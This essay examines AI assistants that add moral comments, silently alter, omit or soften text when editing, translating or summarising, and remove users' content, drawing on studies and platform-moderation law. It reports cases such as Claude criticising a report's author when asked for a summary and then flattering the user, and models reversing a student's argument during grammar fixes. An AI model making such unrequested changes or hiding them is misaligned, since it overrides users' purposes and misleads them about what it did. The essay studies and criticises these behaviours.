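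This chatbot was instructed to persuade and had a whole conversation in which to do it. An assistant that adds one sentence about hunting to an answer, without instructions to persuade, presumably has a smaller effect. The experiment is better evidence of what could happen if a developer wrote a moral aim into the system prompt and the assistant pursued it over months of ordinary use. Telling users about the aim might not protect them enough, since Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after researchers had warned them of the bias.

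### Moral verdicts in ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude that were not part of an experiment. The researchers used software that summarises conversations so that they did not need to read them. Two of the four researchers work for Claude's developer.

The study defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or went on to do, the study mainly measured the *potential* for each of these. For example, a conversation has the potential to distort value judgments when the user hands moral questions over to the assistant.

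The most common kind of severe potential, which concerned false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, so severe distortion of value judgments must be rarer still. The problems were concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some of these, the assistant acted as a moral arbiter, calling a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side, and telling the user what to do about the relationship without asking what the user valued. These are evaluative labels too, applied to people who aren't there to object. The researchers also found that some users sent messages the assistant had written and later regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

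Users asked for most of these moral judgments, often repeatedly. The study shows how readily some users defer to an assistant's verdict, but because most of the judgments were requested, it is weaker evidence about unwanted remarks.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, so a developer cannot treat good ratings as proof that its assistant's moral comments do no harm. Such conversations became more common in the same feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but a change in who submits feedback may be part of the reason.

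The measure depends on a disputed position about moral paternalism. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own judgments risks disempowering its user, however good its intentions. Someone who thinks people are better off losing bad values would not count every such substitution as a harm, and might approve of an assistant that talked a contented gambler into feeling ashamed.

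### The summary of the Albanese report

A dispute from November 2026 concerns a comment the user had not requested. *AI and the dangers of bias dressed up as balance*, by the former Australian diplomat John Menadue, describes it in *Pearls and Irritations*, the policy journal he founded. He had asked Claude to summarise a report by Francesca Albanese, the United Nations special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories. The report, *Truth under the Rubble*, went to the General Assembly in July 2026 and concerns media coverage of Gaza. According to *The Destruction of Truth* (Klein, 2026), its central finding is that destroying the truth has become integral to destroying a people.

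Cook (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI confesses it’s been trained to protect Israel* that Claude criticised Albanese instead of providing a summary. Cook, a journalist who sides with Menadue against Claude, calls the reply a "character assassination", but how to judge Claude depends on what the reply contained. The United States has imposed sanctions on Albanese, and a sentence noting this would be background, whereas a paragraph on her supposed bigotry would clearly be moral comment.

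There is a reasonable case for adding some context, because a reader who asks for a summary of a disputed document often wants to know how far to trust it. The words "UN report" suggest that the United Nations endorses the contents, but special rapporteurs are independent experts who report their own findings. The reader may also want to know that other organisations question the author's impartiality. UN Watch's *Albanese Never Signed a Joint UN Expert Statement* (2026) finds that Albanese has not backed any joint statement by UN experts on Russian human rights violations. UN Watch is an advocacy group and a persistent critic of Albanese, but a good human researcher might well mention the controversy to an employer who had never heard of it.

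Menadue, who had asked what the report said, was not that reader. Whether its author signed statements about Russia has almost no bearing on whether newspapers covered Gaza fairly. A reader who sees the criticism first will also read the rest in that light, which is what the library association feared would happen with labels based on a creator's background or views. Without the summary, a reader cannot judge whether the criticism is deserved.

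Background about a controversial person can also be false. Dawn's *Fury mounts over ‘false’ claims against UN rapporteur* (2026) reports that European ministers refused to retract their criticism of the rapporteur, Albanese, after media reports confirmed that she had never called Israel the "common enemy of humanity". An assistant that gathered criticism from the news that month could have passed on the invented quotation as background.

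If Cook's description is fair, Anthropic's standards support Menadue. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says answers on political topics should help people reach their own conclusions, not steer them. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) says Claude should aim to treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. A reply that attacks an author and leaves out the author's argument meets neither standard.

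Jonathan Stray, one of the researchers behind the six-month experiment on social media feeds, proposes a more exact test in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). Under his test, an answer on a controversial topic is neutral when as many people as possible on each side would say that it fairly includes their perspective, and when the same percentage of each side approves. This is easier for a summary than it sounds, because although Albanese's supporters and critics disagree about whether the report is right, many on both sides could agree on what it says. They would be far less likely to agree on a description of its author's character.

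The assistant could have served both kinds of reader by giving the summary first, then adding a separate line to say that Albanese's work is disputed and offer to explain by whom and why. To be fair, it would have to make the same offer with reports by Albanese's opponents.

### Claude's account of its own bias

When Menadue questioned the reply, Claude generated a long admission that concluded, "That is not neutrality. It is a form of structural bias." Claude attributed the problem to training on Western media and American government framing, and many readers were impressed by the admission.

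The admission is weak evidence about how Anthropic trained the model. A language model has no record of its training, so it composes an explanation from general knowledge about AI and from the conversation, in which the user had already made the accusation. Models also tend to agree with users, and in the same passage this one compliments Menadue on his deep knowledge of Palestine.

Cook rightly warns readers not to mistake the admission for self-reflection, but then uses it as evidence, writing that the training data is skewed towards Western sources "as it admits above". A critic with very different politics, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, asked Claude why its value judgments kept favouring regulation and praised its explanation as remarkably "self-aware". If critics with opposing complaints can each get an explanation that suits them, the explanations cannot show which critic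 is right.

Menadue's complaint may still be correct, since a model that learns mostly from English-language text could well absorb the assumptions of the English-language press. Anybody can check Claude's statement that the same request in a new conversation would produce the same reply. A researcher could make the request 50 times, do the same with reports by UN Watch, and count how often the replies include unrequested criticism of the author.

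## Rewriting and leaving things out

A sentence that an assistant has changed inside a document is harder to notice than a label on a saved page or a missing file. The document keeps its name and place, the text still reads smoothly, and the user can find the change only by comparing the new version with the old one. Users often can't or won't do this, because someone who asks for a translation usually can't read the original, and someone who asks for a summary is trying to avoid reading it.

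Ordinary errors also make changes made on moral grounds harder to recognise. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, such as coding and music notation. Even the strongest models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 rounds of editing. The damage came from a few severe errors that the models did not point out. The errors showed no sign of a moral purpose, but a user who finds a sentence missing from such a document has little reason to suspect that the model removed it on moral grounds.

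### Editing a draft

Suppose a user writes to a brother, "You stole from Mum and I will never forgive you," and asks an assistant to correct the letter's grammar. The assistant returns "I was hurt by how you handled Mum's money, and I need some time." This withdraws the user's accusation, though the new sentence is kinder and perhaps wiser. The brother will believe that the user wrote it.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested how much models change a text when asked for small corrections. They had three models revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models frequently changed the writer's conclusion. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent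 cons". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote instead that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which no longer supports the student's conclusion.

That change favours a technology, so it is hardly a moral intervention, but it shows that telling a model to leave the content alone may not protect it. In general revisions, the models used 37–54% more positive words but also 24–38% more negative ones, so they did not simply soften the essays. The students' own revisions typically changed each category of emotion by less than 5%.

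Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model. Those who had the model write much of the text produced 68.9% more neutral essays than the 45 who worked without one. But participants chose how much to rely on the model, and those with no firm opinion may have relied on it most.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on how edited text affects readers. In it, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. One of three models then produced its own version from the writer's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating, and the writer edited this until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the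 AI-assisted writers seemed 3.7 points less angry, 3.5 points less disgusted and 9.6 points more optimistic, but also 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. Models given the writer's full paragraph distorted readers' impressions about half as much as models given only the rating.

The writers changed the AI version only 23% of the time, and they preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. In just over half of those cases, they explained that it reflected their opinion better. But they also said they would dislike several of its effects, such as seeming more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 writers, warnings about such effects did not reliably change how often people edited or preferred the AI text. A user's approval of a draft is therefore weak evidence that it preserves their meaning.

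Developers can reduce the distortion, but writers may like the results less. Röttger and colleagues found that telling the model to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect. They then generated several versions of each paragraph and used trained scoring models to choose the one closest to the writer's position. This cut the exaggeration by 54.6%, but writers preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. A company that tunes its assistant to please users may therefore have little reason to make it more faithful.

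### Translating

Suppose a landlord writes to a tenant in Polish, "Pay by Friday, you parasite, or I'll throw your things into the street." The tenant, who doesn't read Polish, asks an assistant for a translation and gets "Please pay by Friday, or I will have to ask you to leave." By removing the abuse, the assistant has also removed the threat to throw out the tenant's belongings, which the tenant might want to show to a lawyer.

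Professional interpreters have rules against altering or omitting what a speaker says. The American model code for court interpreters requires a complete and accurate rendering, with nothing changed, left out or added. An earlier code of the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators expressly required interpreters to include "derogatory or vulgar remarks" and to convey obvious untruths as the speaker had uttered them. In court, a polite rendering of a rude witness gives the jury a false impression of that witness. The Australian code also stated that interpreters are not responsible for what their clients say and required them to withdraw if they could not stay objective, so an interpreter with a moral objection could leave the job but could not clean up the speaker's language.

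A court interpreter serves several parties who all rely on the same words, but an assistant translating a private letter may serve only the person reading it. If that person asks for a gentler version, the assistant is doing its job when it softens the wording.

The clearest measurement of softening comes from a study of paraphrase. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase 23,347 English sentences containing slurs, insults and slang, three times each, with no instructions about tone. The model usually toned down offensive language. Linguists rated a sample without knowing which sentences were originals, and only 37.9% of the derogatory sentences and 15.6% of the taboo ones kept their rating after paraphrasing. About half of the taboo sentences became merely informal. The model directly refused only 232 of the 70,041 paraphrases, or about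 one in 300.

These figures may overstate the moral element, because a paraphrase needs different words and the nearest substitute for a slur is often a neutral one. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model. Still, in one example the softening may have removed a gay writer's own joke. The original sentence used an anti-gay slur as a greeting. Two paraphrases replaced the slur with "individual" and the third dropped it. The sentence looks like a letter to Dan Savage, a gay advice columnist who for years had readers address him by that word to reclaim it.

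Research on translation has found both losses and gains in emotional language. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) compared Italian versions of passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*. The published human translation contained 738 words linked to emotions, compared with 717 in GPT-4's version and 636 in the version by Mistral, the smallest model. In the paper's other test, two different systems translated a large sample of Italian science fiction into English, and both tended to add emotional words. Neither test isolated insults or threats, so they provide little evidence about moral softening.

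*Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that models with safety training sometimes refuse to translate toxic text. A refusal would inconvenience the tenant, but they would at least know to ask someone else.

### Summarising

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a long letter from an uncle. The uncle has had a hip operation, bought a dog, planned a visit for June and won £900 at the races. The summary covers the operation, the dog and the visit, but leaves out the win because the assistant disapproves of gambling. Everything in the summary is true, but the user doesn't learn the uncle's best news and so doesn't mention it in the reply.

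In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. They used another model to classify each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's classification differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases. Depending on the model, 8.9% to 13.1% of interview summaries made a negative source neutral, and 7.3% to 8.6% made a neutral source negative. Among the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. These changes look more like bland writing than editing on moral grounds, and the models were small or already old.

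In the same experiment, the summary was noticeably closer to the beginning of the source than to its middle in 5.94% of cases. If an uncle mentions his winnings at the races halfway through a letter, the summary might therefore omit them because of their position rather than because of moral disapproval. An investigator could test this by moving the races to the first paragraph and asking for the summary again.

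### Continuing a text

Suppose a novelist writes a scene in which a man bets the rent money, then asks an assistant for the next paragraph. The assistant has the man lose, go home and promise his wife that he will never bet again. The novelist's own sentences are unchanged, so comparing versions would not reveal the moral judgment. It affects only what happens next, and the novelist may accept the ending without considering one in which the man wins.

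Experiments on suggested text show that such steering can affect what people think as well as what they write. In an early experiment, described in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and were also more likely to report the same opinion afterwards.

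Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues (2026) ran two further experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Teng and colleagues cite this research when they discuss the failure of warnings. As participants wrote, an assistant suggested biased completions. The subjects included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Particle's *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and adds that most participants found the suggestions reasonable and did not recognise the bias.

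Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift in their attitudes. The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people writing the biased view themselves, which can change their attitude to it. But Particle reports that attitudes shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text. If so, the researchers' explanation is incomplete, and reading a suggestion while forming a thought may be enough to change someone's attitude.

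In both sets of experiments, the researchers deliberately biased the assistants, so the results show what a biased assistant can do but not how biased ordinary assistants are. None of the participants was writing fiction, where a suggestion about a character may affect the writer's own views less.

### Announced editions and silent changes

Editors have altered texts on moral grounds for centuries, often openly. Thomas Bowdler, an English doctor, published *The Family Shakespeare* in 1818, expanding a selection that his sister Henrietta had prepared in 1807. He stated on the title page that he had added nothing to the original and had left out whatever "cannot with propriety be read aloud in a family". People have mocked the edition ever since, and the word "bowdlerise" comes from his name. But buyers knew the text had been cut, and they could get the full Shakespeare elsewhere.

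The announcement was not quite accurate, because the edition also replaced some words, for example changing "God!" to "Heavens!". Readers could discover this only because they had access to the original, so a notice alone is not enough.

In February 2023 the *Daily Telegraph* reported that the publisher Puffin had made hundreds of changes to Roald Dahl's children's books. Augustus Gloop, the greedy boy in *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, was now "enormous" instead of "fat". In *The Witches*, where the witches wear wigs to hide their bald heads, Puffin added a sentence saying there is nothing wrong with women wearing wigs. The books carried a notice that Puffin regularly reviewed the language, but no list of the changes. After protests, Puffin said it would also sell the older texts as a "classic" collection, so buyers of printed books could choose between the versions, roughly as Bowdler's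 readers could.

Some owners of e-books had no such choice. *The Times* reported that copies they had already bought had changed to the new wording under the same title. Amazon's promise after the Orwell deletions does not cover readers outside the United States.

Bowdler's readers knew beforehand that someone had cut the text and on what principle, and they could choose the uncut version. An assistant can give users the same knowledge and choice with one line above a translation, such as "Two insults left out. Show the full version?" The notice has to be specific, because a tenant who read only "Edited for tone", which is about as informative as Puffin's notice, would not learn that the landlord had made a threat.

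A user's own draft needs stronger safeguards than Bowdler's edition of Shakespeare, whose readers don't blame Shakespeare for Bowdler's wording. If an assistant softens a user's letter to a brother, the brother isn't told about the change and will attribute every word to the user. The user therefore has to see the change before the letter goes out.

### Developers' rules on transforming text

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay. The user probably doesn't want radical changes, so an assistant that made substantive edits to the content would be interpreting the request "too liberally". In a similar example about software, an assistant that is fixing one bug should point out others, but not necessarily fix them. By analogy, an assistant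 that is correcting the grammar of a letter could mention that the word "never" is hard to take back, and leave it in.

Whether the assistant may change a letter's message depends on how narrow the request is. "Improve the flow" clearly excludes such a change, but "make this letter better" might not. A user who asks only for a better letter could want a more effective accusation or a more forgiving letter, and the assistant cannot tell which from the draft.

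Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant should comply with limited requests to translate, paraphrase, summarise or correct text that the user supplies, even if the result would normally be off limits. OpenAI reasons that transforming the text adds little risk because the user already has it, and that many simpler tools could do the same job. However, the assistant may not add new disallowed material, fill in missing parts or repair instructions for causing harm. The user must also include the text itself, because the assistant may not use a link or a title to fetch disallowed content. A researcher could therefore paste in an extremist pamphlet for translation, but the rule would not cover a request to translate it from a link.

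This rule is mainly about whether the assistant should do the task. It also restricts what the assistant may add, but a translation that left out the landlord's insults would not obviously break it. Another rule in the *Model Spec* fits that case better. When higher-level instructions materially change an answer, the assistant must not mislead the user by applying them silently. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people. The assistant writes the advertisement without the exclusion and tells the user that it has left it out.

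Instructions explicitly marked as confidential are an exception, so the maker of a family-friendly reading app could have its assistant soften bad language without telling customers. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

### A standard of fidelity

A developer might object that no version of a text is neutral. Every summary leaves out most of its source, and translators inevitably change a text's tone. In *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025) found that both human and machine translations move a text's emotional vocabulary towards what is usual in the new language. On this view, if some change is unavoidable, leaving out the uncle's winnings is just one more editorial choice.

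Shortening a text means leaving something out, so no standard can demand that nothing change. But having to leave something out isn't a moral reason for choosing what to omit. The user's purpose usually provides a better reason. A user who wants to keep up with the uncle's life would want to know about the win, but if the user asked only for dates to put in a calendar, the assistant could leave out both the win and the dog.

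Changing one detail of the letter can show why the assistant left out the races. Suppose the uncle had won £900 in a photography competition instead. If the assistant would have included that win, it left out the races on moral grounds. One summary is weak evidence, because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, but a researcher could run the comparison on hundreds of letters.

A workable standard is that an assistant should preserve whatever matters to the user's purpose, including the text's force and tone, and should tell the user about any change it makes for reasons other than that purpose. What this requires depends on the task.

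| Task | What the assistant should preserve | How someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Each claim and its strength, unless the user asked to change them | Compare the old and new wording |
| Translating | Threats, insults and tone as well as information | Ask a bilingual reader whether both versions would cause the same offence |
| Summarising | Whatever the user needs for the purpose they gave | Substitute an innocent item of equal importance |
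| Continuing | The direction the writer has set | Ask for several continuations and see whether they all teach the same lesson |

The standard allows moral editing that the user wants. When a teacher asks for a summary of a murder trial for ten-year-olds, the request implies leaving out the gore, so the assistant doesn't need to list each detail it omits. Similarly, a user who asks for grammar corrections expects them, so the assistant needs to point out only changes to meaning or tone.

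The duty to tell the user is the weak point, because an assistant can report only the departures it detects. A model that reverses a student's argument while correcting the grammar may well describe its work as a grammar correction. For edits, ordinary comparison software solves most of the problem by marking every word that differs, whatever the assistant reports. It doesn't help with translations or summaries, where nearly all the words are new. For those, the best safeguard is to keep the original one click away, and to have a person check a translation when much depends on its tone, as with the landlord's message.

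## Removing content and the precedent of content moderation

Removal is the most drastic change an assistant can make to a user's own content. Users still have a letter after an assistant softens it, and they can scroll to a link it has moved down a list, but they can't find a link it has deleted. The obvious precedent is social media, where companies have removed lawful posts for years, partly on moral grounds, and have had to defend the practice in court.

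### Why platforms remove lawful posts

Platforms remove illegal posts largely because the law requires it. They also remove many legal posts, including pornography and, in the United States, hate speech.

Social media platforms remove content partly because other people would see it. Someone who opens Facebook to look at a cousin's wedding photos has not asked to see a stranger's video of a dog being beaten. Removing the video deprives one person of an audience but may spare thousands of others from seeing it.

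Another argument is that a platform expresses a view through what it selects. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could moderate posts. The Texas law banned them from removing or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts because those courts had not fully considered what the laws covered. But the majority also explained why Texas would probably lose over main feeds such as Facebook's. It reasoned that a company that compiles other people's posts into a feed creates its own expression, as a newspaper editor or parade organiser does, and that the First Amendment protects its choice of what to leave out, even if it accepts nearly everything.

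Tom McBrien, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, reads the decision more narrowly, arguing that the Court treated curation as expression only where that curation enforces a platform's content guidelines (McBrien 2024, *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*).

Communities also need rules. A forum for bereaved parents cannot work if visitors are free to mock them, and a chess forum that lets everyone argue about football will lose the members who came to discuss chess.

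Many Americans support some removal of lawful posts. Kozyreva and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, showed 2,564 of them hypothetical posts that denied the Holocaust, an election result or climate change, or that opposed vaccination, and asked whether to remove each post and whether to punish the account. They varied details of the cases, such as how much harm the post had done, to see how much each detail mattered. Most choices favoured removal, from 58% for climate change denial to 71% for Holocaust denial. Respondents were more willing to act if the consequences were severe or the account had posted misinformation before, and more reluctant to suspend an account than to remove a post. Republicans were less willing than Democrats or independents to remove posts or suspend accounts.

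An account's follower count made little or no difference, which fits badly with the argument about other users, because a post with a million readers exposes far more people than a post with a hundred. Respondents may have objected more to the act of spreading such claims than to how many people they reached. Still, every account in the survey had posted something for others to read, so the survey did not test whether people would delete the same article from someone's bookmarks.

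### When the only reader is the owner

The argument from exposure depends on content reaching people who don't want to see it, but the only person exposed to the hunting forum in a private folder is the user who saved it.

The remaining argument for removal is that it protects other people, since a user could post a saved extremist pamphlet or use a saved manual to plan an attack. But a platform can remove the pamphlet if the user posts it, when there is an audience to protect, and an assistant can refuse to help with an attack without deleting the manual. Deleting the user's copy would achieve little in either case, since most saved pages are still on the web. Images of child sexual abuse are different because every copy continues the harm to the child. The law bans possession for that reason, so a company can act against them without a moral rule of its own.

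The argument from expression is weaker still, because people don't take a friend's bookmarks for a statement by OpenAI. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court limited protection to companies engaged in expression of their own, and it left open how the two laws would apply to services such as direct messaging. A private folder is more like a collection of messages than a curated feed. In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether any human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model decides what is hateful.

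The argument does apply to what an assistant writes, because a summary or a draft is partly the developer's product. That could justify declining to write something, but not deleting what the user wrote. The ruling also protects companies from governments, so Facebook's right to leave out a post despite Texas's objections does not give a storage company the right to delete a customer's files.

Community rules are meant to let members share a space. A folder with only one reader has no newcomers who might be driven away, and that reader can make and change the rules at any time. A family or an office that shares a drive does need rules, but its members or managers should set them, rather than the assistant's developer.

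Platforms also remove some lawful posts to protect readers, and several ban posts that encourage self-harm or extreme dieting. This reason still applies to a private folder, because the owner may be the person at risk. But it is paternalistic, and the precedent of content moderation does not answer the objections to paternalism, because an assistant can ask the folder's only reader before removing anything, whereas a platform has to decide for thousands of readers it cannot consult.

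### Notice, reasons and appeal

Moderators make many mistakes, and lawmakers have responded by giving users rights. The most developed of these rights are in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. Article 14 requires platforms to publish their moderation rules, Article 17 requires them to give users reasons for their decisions, and Article 20 requires them to let users appeal.

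| Safeguard | What the Act requires | An equivalent for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules (Article 14) | The company states in its terms, in plain language, what it restricts and how, including any use of software to decide | The developer states which lawful material the assistant might remove before the user gives it access |
| Reasons (Article 17) | The company tells the affected user what it restricted, on what facts, under which rule, whether software was involved and how to challenge the decision | The assistant lists each item with the rule it applied and the place where it put a copy |
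| Appeal (Article 20) | The user can complain free of charge for at least six months, and software alone may not decide the complaint | The user can restore the item, and that settles the matter |

Article 17 covers demotion as well as removal, so a company must still give reasons if it demotes a post instead of deleting it. An assistant's developer could adopt the same rule and have the assistant give reasons when it moves a user's file to the bottom of a folder.

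Appeals would have to work differently than they do on a platform, where somebody has to judge between the opposing interests of the person who posted and the people who might read the post. A private folder has no such conflict. If the owner of a deleted gambling page had to make a case to the developer for restoring it, the developer would be judging what the owner may read.

The Act also lets a platform wait until it removes a post to give its reasons. That is usually soon enough, because people who post a photo tend to have the original on their phone, but an assistant may delete the only copy. Article 20 gives users six months to complain, which is of little use if the storage service empties its trash after 30 days. An assistant that followed the article would have to keep removed items for at least as long as the user could object.

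Companies often object that explaining every decision is impractical. Florida's law required a "thorough rationale" within seven days of each removal. Texas required an explanation at the time of removal and an answer to any appeal within 14 days. One federal appeals court thought Florida's rule was too burdensome for platforms making millions of decisions a day, while another thought platforms could expand the complaints process they already had. The Supreme Court left the dispute unresolved. An assistant has no comparable difficulty, because it is usually in conversation with the one person affected, and a model that can label a page immoral can also write a sentence explaining why.

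These duties would apply to only some assistants. A company that stores a folder of links online provides hosting under the Act, so in Europe it should state its restrictions in advance and give reasons when it removes a link under its terms. The right to complain applies only to services that spread content to the public, so it would not cover a private folder. An assistant that runs on the user's own computer does not host content for anyone, so probably none of the three articles applies to it.

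In August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings heavier duties from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that it is unsettled whether the chat function will ever be designated separately. They think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Even then, OpenAI would be assessing risks to society, such as effects on elections and public health, and none of these duties would give an individual user a right to have a removed link restored.

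Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine the largest services up to 6% of their worldwide turnover or accept binding promises instead (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). It has imposed some of its biggest fines on companies that removed too little. In July 2026 it fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit and unsafe goods, its largest fine under the Act at that point (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). It also fined Temu, a similar marketplace, €200 million and required it to produce a plan for dealing with illegal products (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026).

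The right to appeal has been slower to take effect. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that users appealing Facebook's and Instagram's decisions could not explain why they disagreed or send evidence. On 30 November 2026 it made commitments from Meta, which owns both platforms, legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta will add a text box for explanations and let users attach up to three files. Meta has four months to make these changes. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial because problems such as unjustified account suspensions remain.

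For years, users of two of the world's largest platforms therefore had a legal right to appeal but no place to write their reasons. A developer could easily offer a similar button, labelled "Tell us if we got this wrong", that doesn't restore any of the removed content.

### Filters that people install

Blocking software that people install themselves is a closer precedent, because it runs on the user's machine and is supposed to work for the user. American law has protected its makers since 1996. A year earlier, a New York court had held the online service Prodigy responsible for what its users posted because it had tried to filter out offensive posts. A rival that filtered nothing had escaped liability. Congress worried that nobody would build the filters parents wanted if filtering made companies liable.

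Section 230(c)(2)(A) of the Communications Decency Act shields companies from civil liability for restricting access, in good faith, to material they consider "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable". Paragraph (B) shields companies that give others the technical means to restrict access to such material.

The company Zango offered free games and videos to people who installed its software and accepted advertisements. Kaspersky, which sold security software, classed Zango's programs as adware and blocked them. According to Zango, users could not override the block, because clicking "Allow" on one warning immediately brought up another saying the download was denied. In *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering the western states, held that Kaspersky was immune from liability whether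 or not users could override the block. The court noted that users had chosen to install Kaspersky's software and, if unhappy, could uninstall it and buy another product. Zango had given up the argument that its programs were not "objectionable", so the court did not decide what that word covers.

Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but pointed out that customers can switch products only if they know about the blocking. He imagined a web browser that filtered search results so that sites critical of its maker never appeared. Its users would not know to complain, and the law as written might protect the maker.

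A case of roughly this kind reached the same court ten years later. Malwarebytes and Enigma sold competing security software. In late 2016 Malwarebytes widened its definition of a "potentially unwanted program" to include programs that users did not seem to like, then began flagging Enigma's two most popular products. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that filter makers do not have "unfettered discretion" to declare things objectionable, and that the immunity does not cover blocking a rival to suppress competition. The majority reasoned that people who choose a filter have to trust it to block what they would want blocked. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the statute protects blocking whatever the provider considers objectionable and that only Congress could narrow it.

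After Enigma won the right to sue Malwarebytes, the trial court dismissed its claims on their merits (Goldman, 2021, *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma's Lawsuit Without Section 230's Help*). In 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived part of the case. It held that in the context of computer security, "malicious" and "threat" were factual claims that Enigma could try to prove false, but "potentially unwanted program" was an opinion.

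This law protects moral filters fairly well. Four of the statute's six specific terms, from "obscene" to "filthy", express moral disapproval, and the court in *Enigma* refused to limit "otherwise objectionable" to sex and violence. If a developer's assistant blocked a betting site out of sincere disapproval, the developer would not be suppressing a competitor, and the betting company would probably find it hard to win damages.

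The user's position is less clear. Zango and Enigma were both companies whose products a filter had blocked, so neither case decided what a filter maker owes a customer whose own notes it has deleted. The statute's definitions might well cover an assistant, since they include software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which fairly describes summarising the news. But paragraph (B) protects a company for giving *others* the means to block things, and an assistant that deletes a user's links on its own initiative has not given the user a tool. Its developer would have to rely on paragraph (A) and show good faith, and telling the user about the deletion would help to show it.

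Immunity from damages also does not make removing content morally right. The ethical reasoning in *Zango* depends on people having bought Kaspersky's software to block malicious programs. Someone who installs a gambling blocker such as Gamban has likewise asked for betting sites to be blocked. Someone who only wants tidy bookmarks has made no such request, so the court's remark in *Enigma* about trust counts against an assistant removing bookmarks it disapproves of.

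Security software often quarantines a suspicious file instead of deleting it. It moves the file somewhere it can't run, tells the user and offers to restore it. An assistant could do the same with a page it judged immoral, such as a hunting forum. But security software quarantines a file because it might damage the computer, and leaving the forum where it is does no damage.

### Scanning private storage

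Companies already search some private files for images of child sexual abuse. This is the strongest case for searching people's storage, because possession is a serious crime and the victims are children. Errors in these searches are therefore useful evidence for judging weaker cases.

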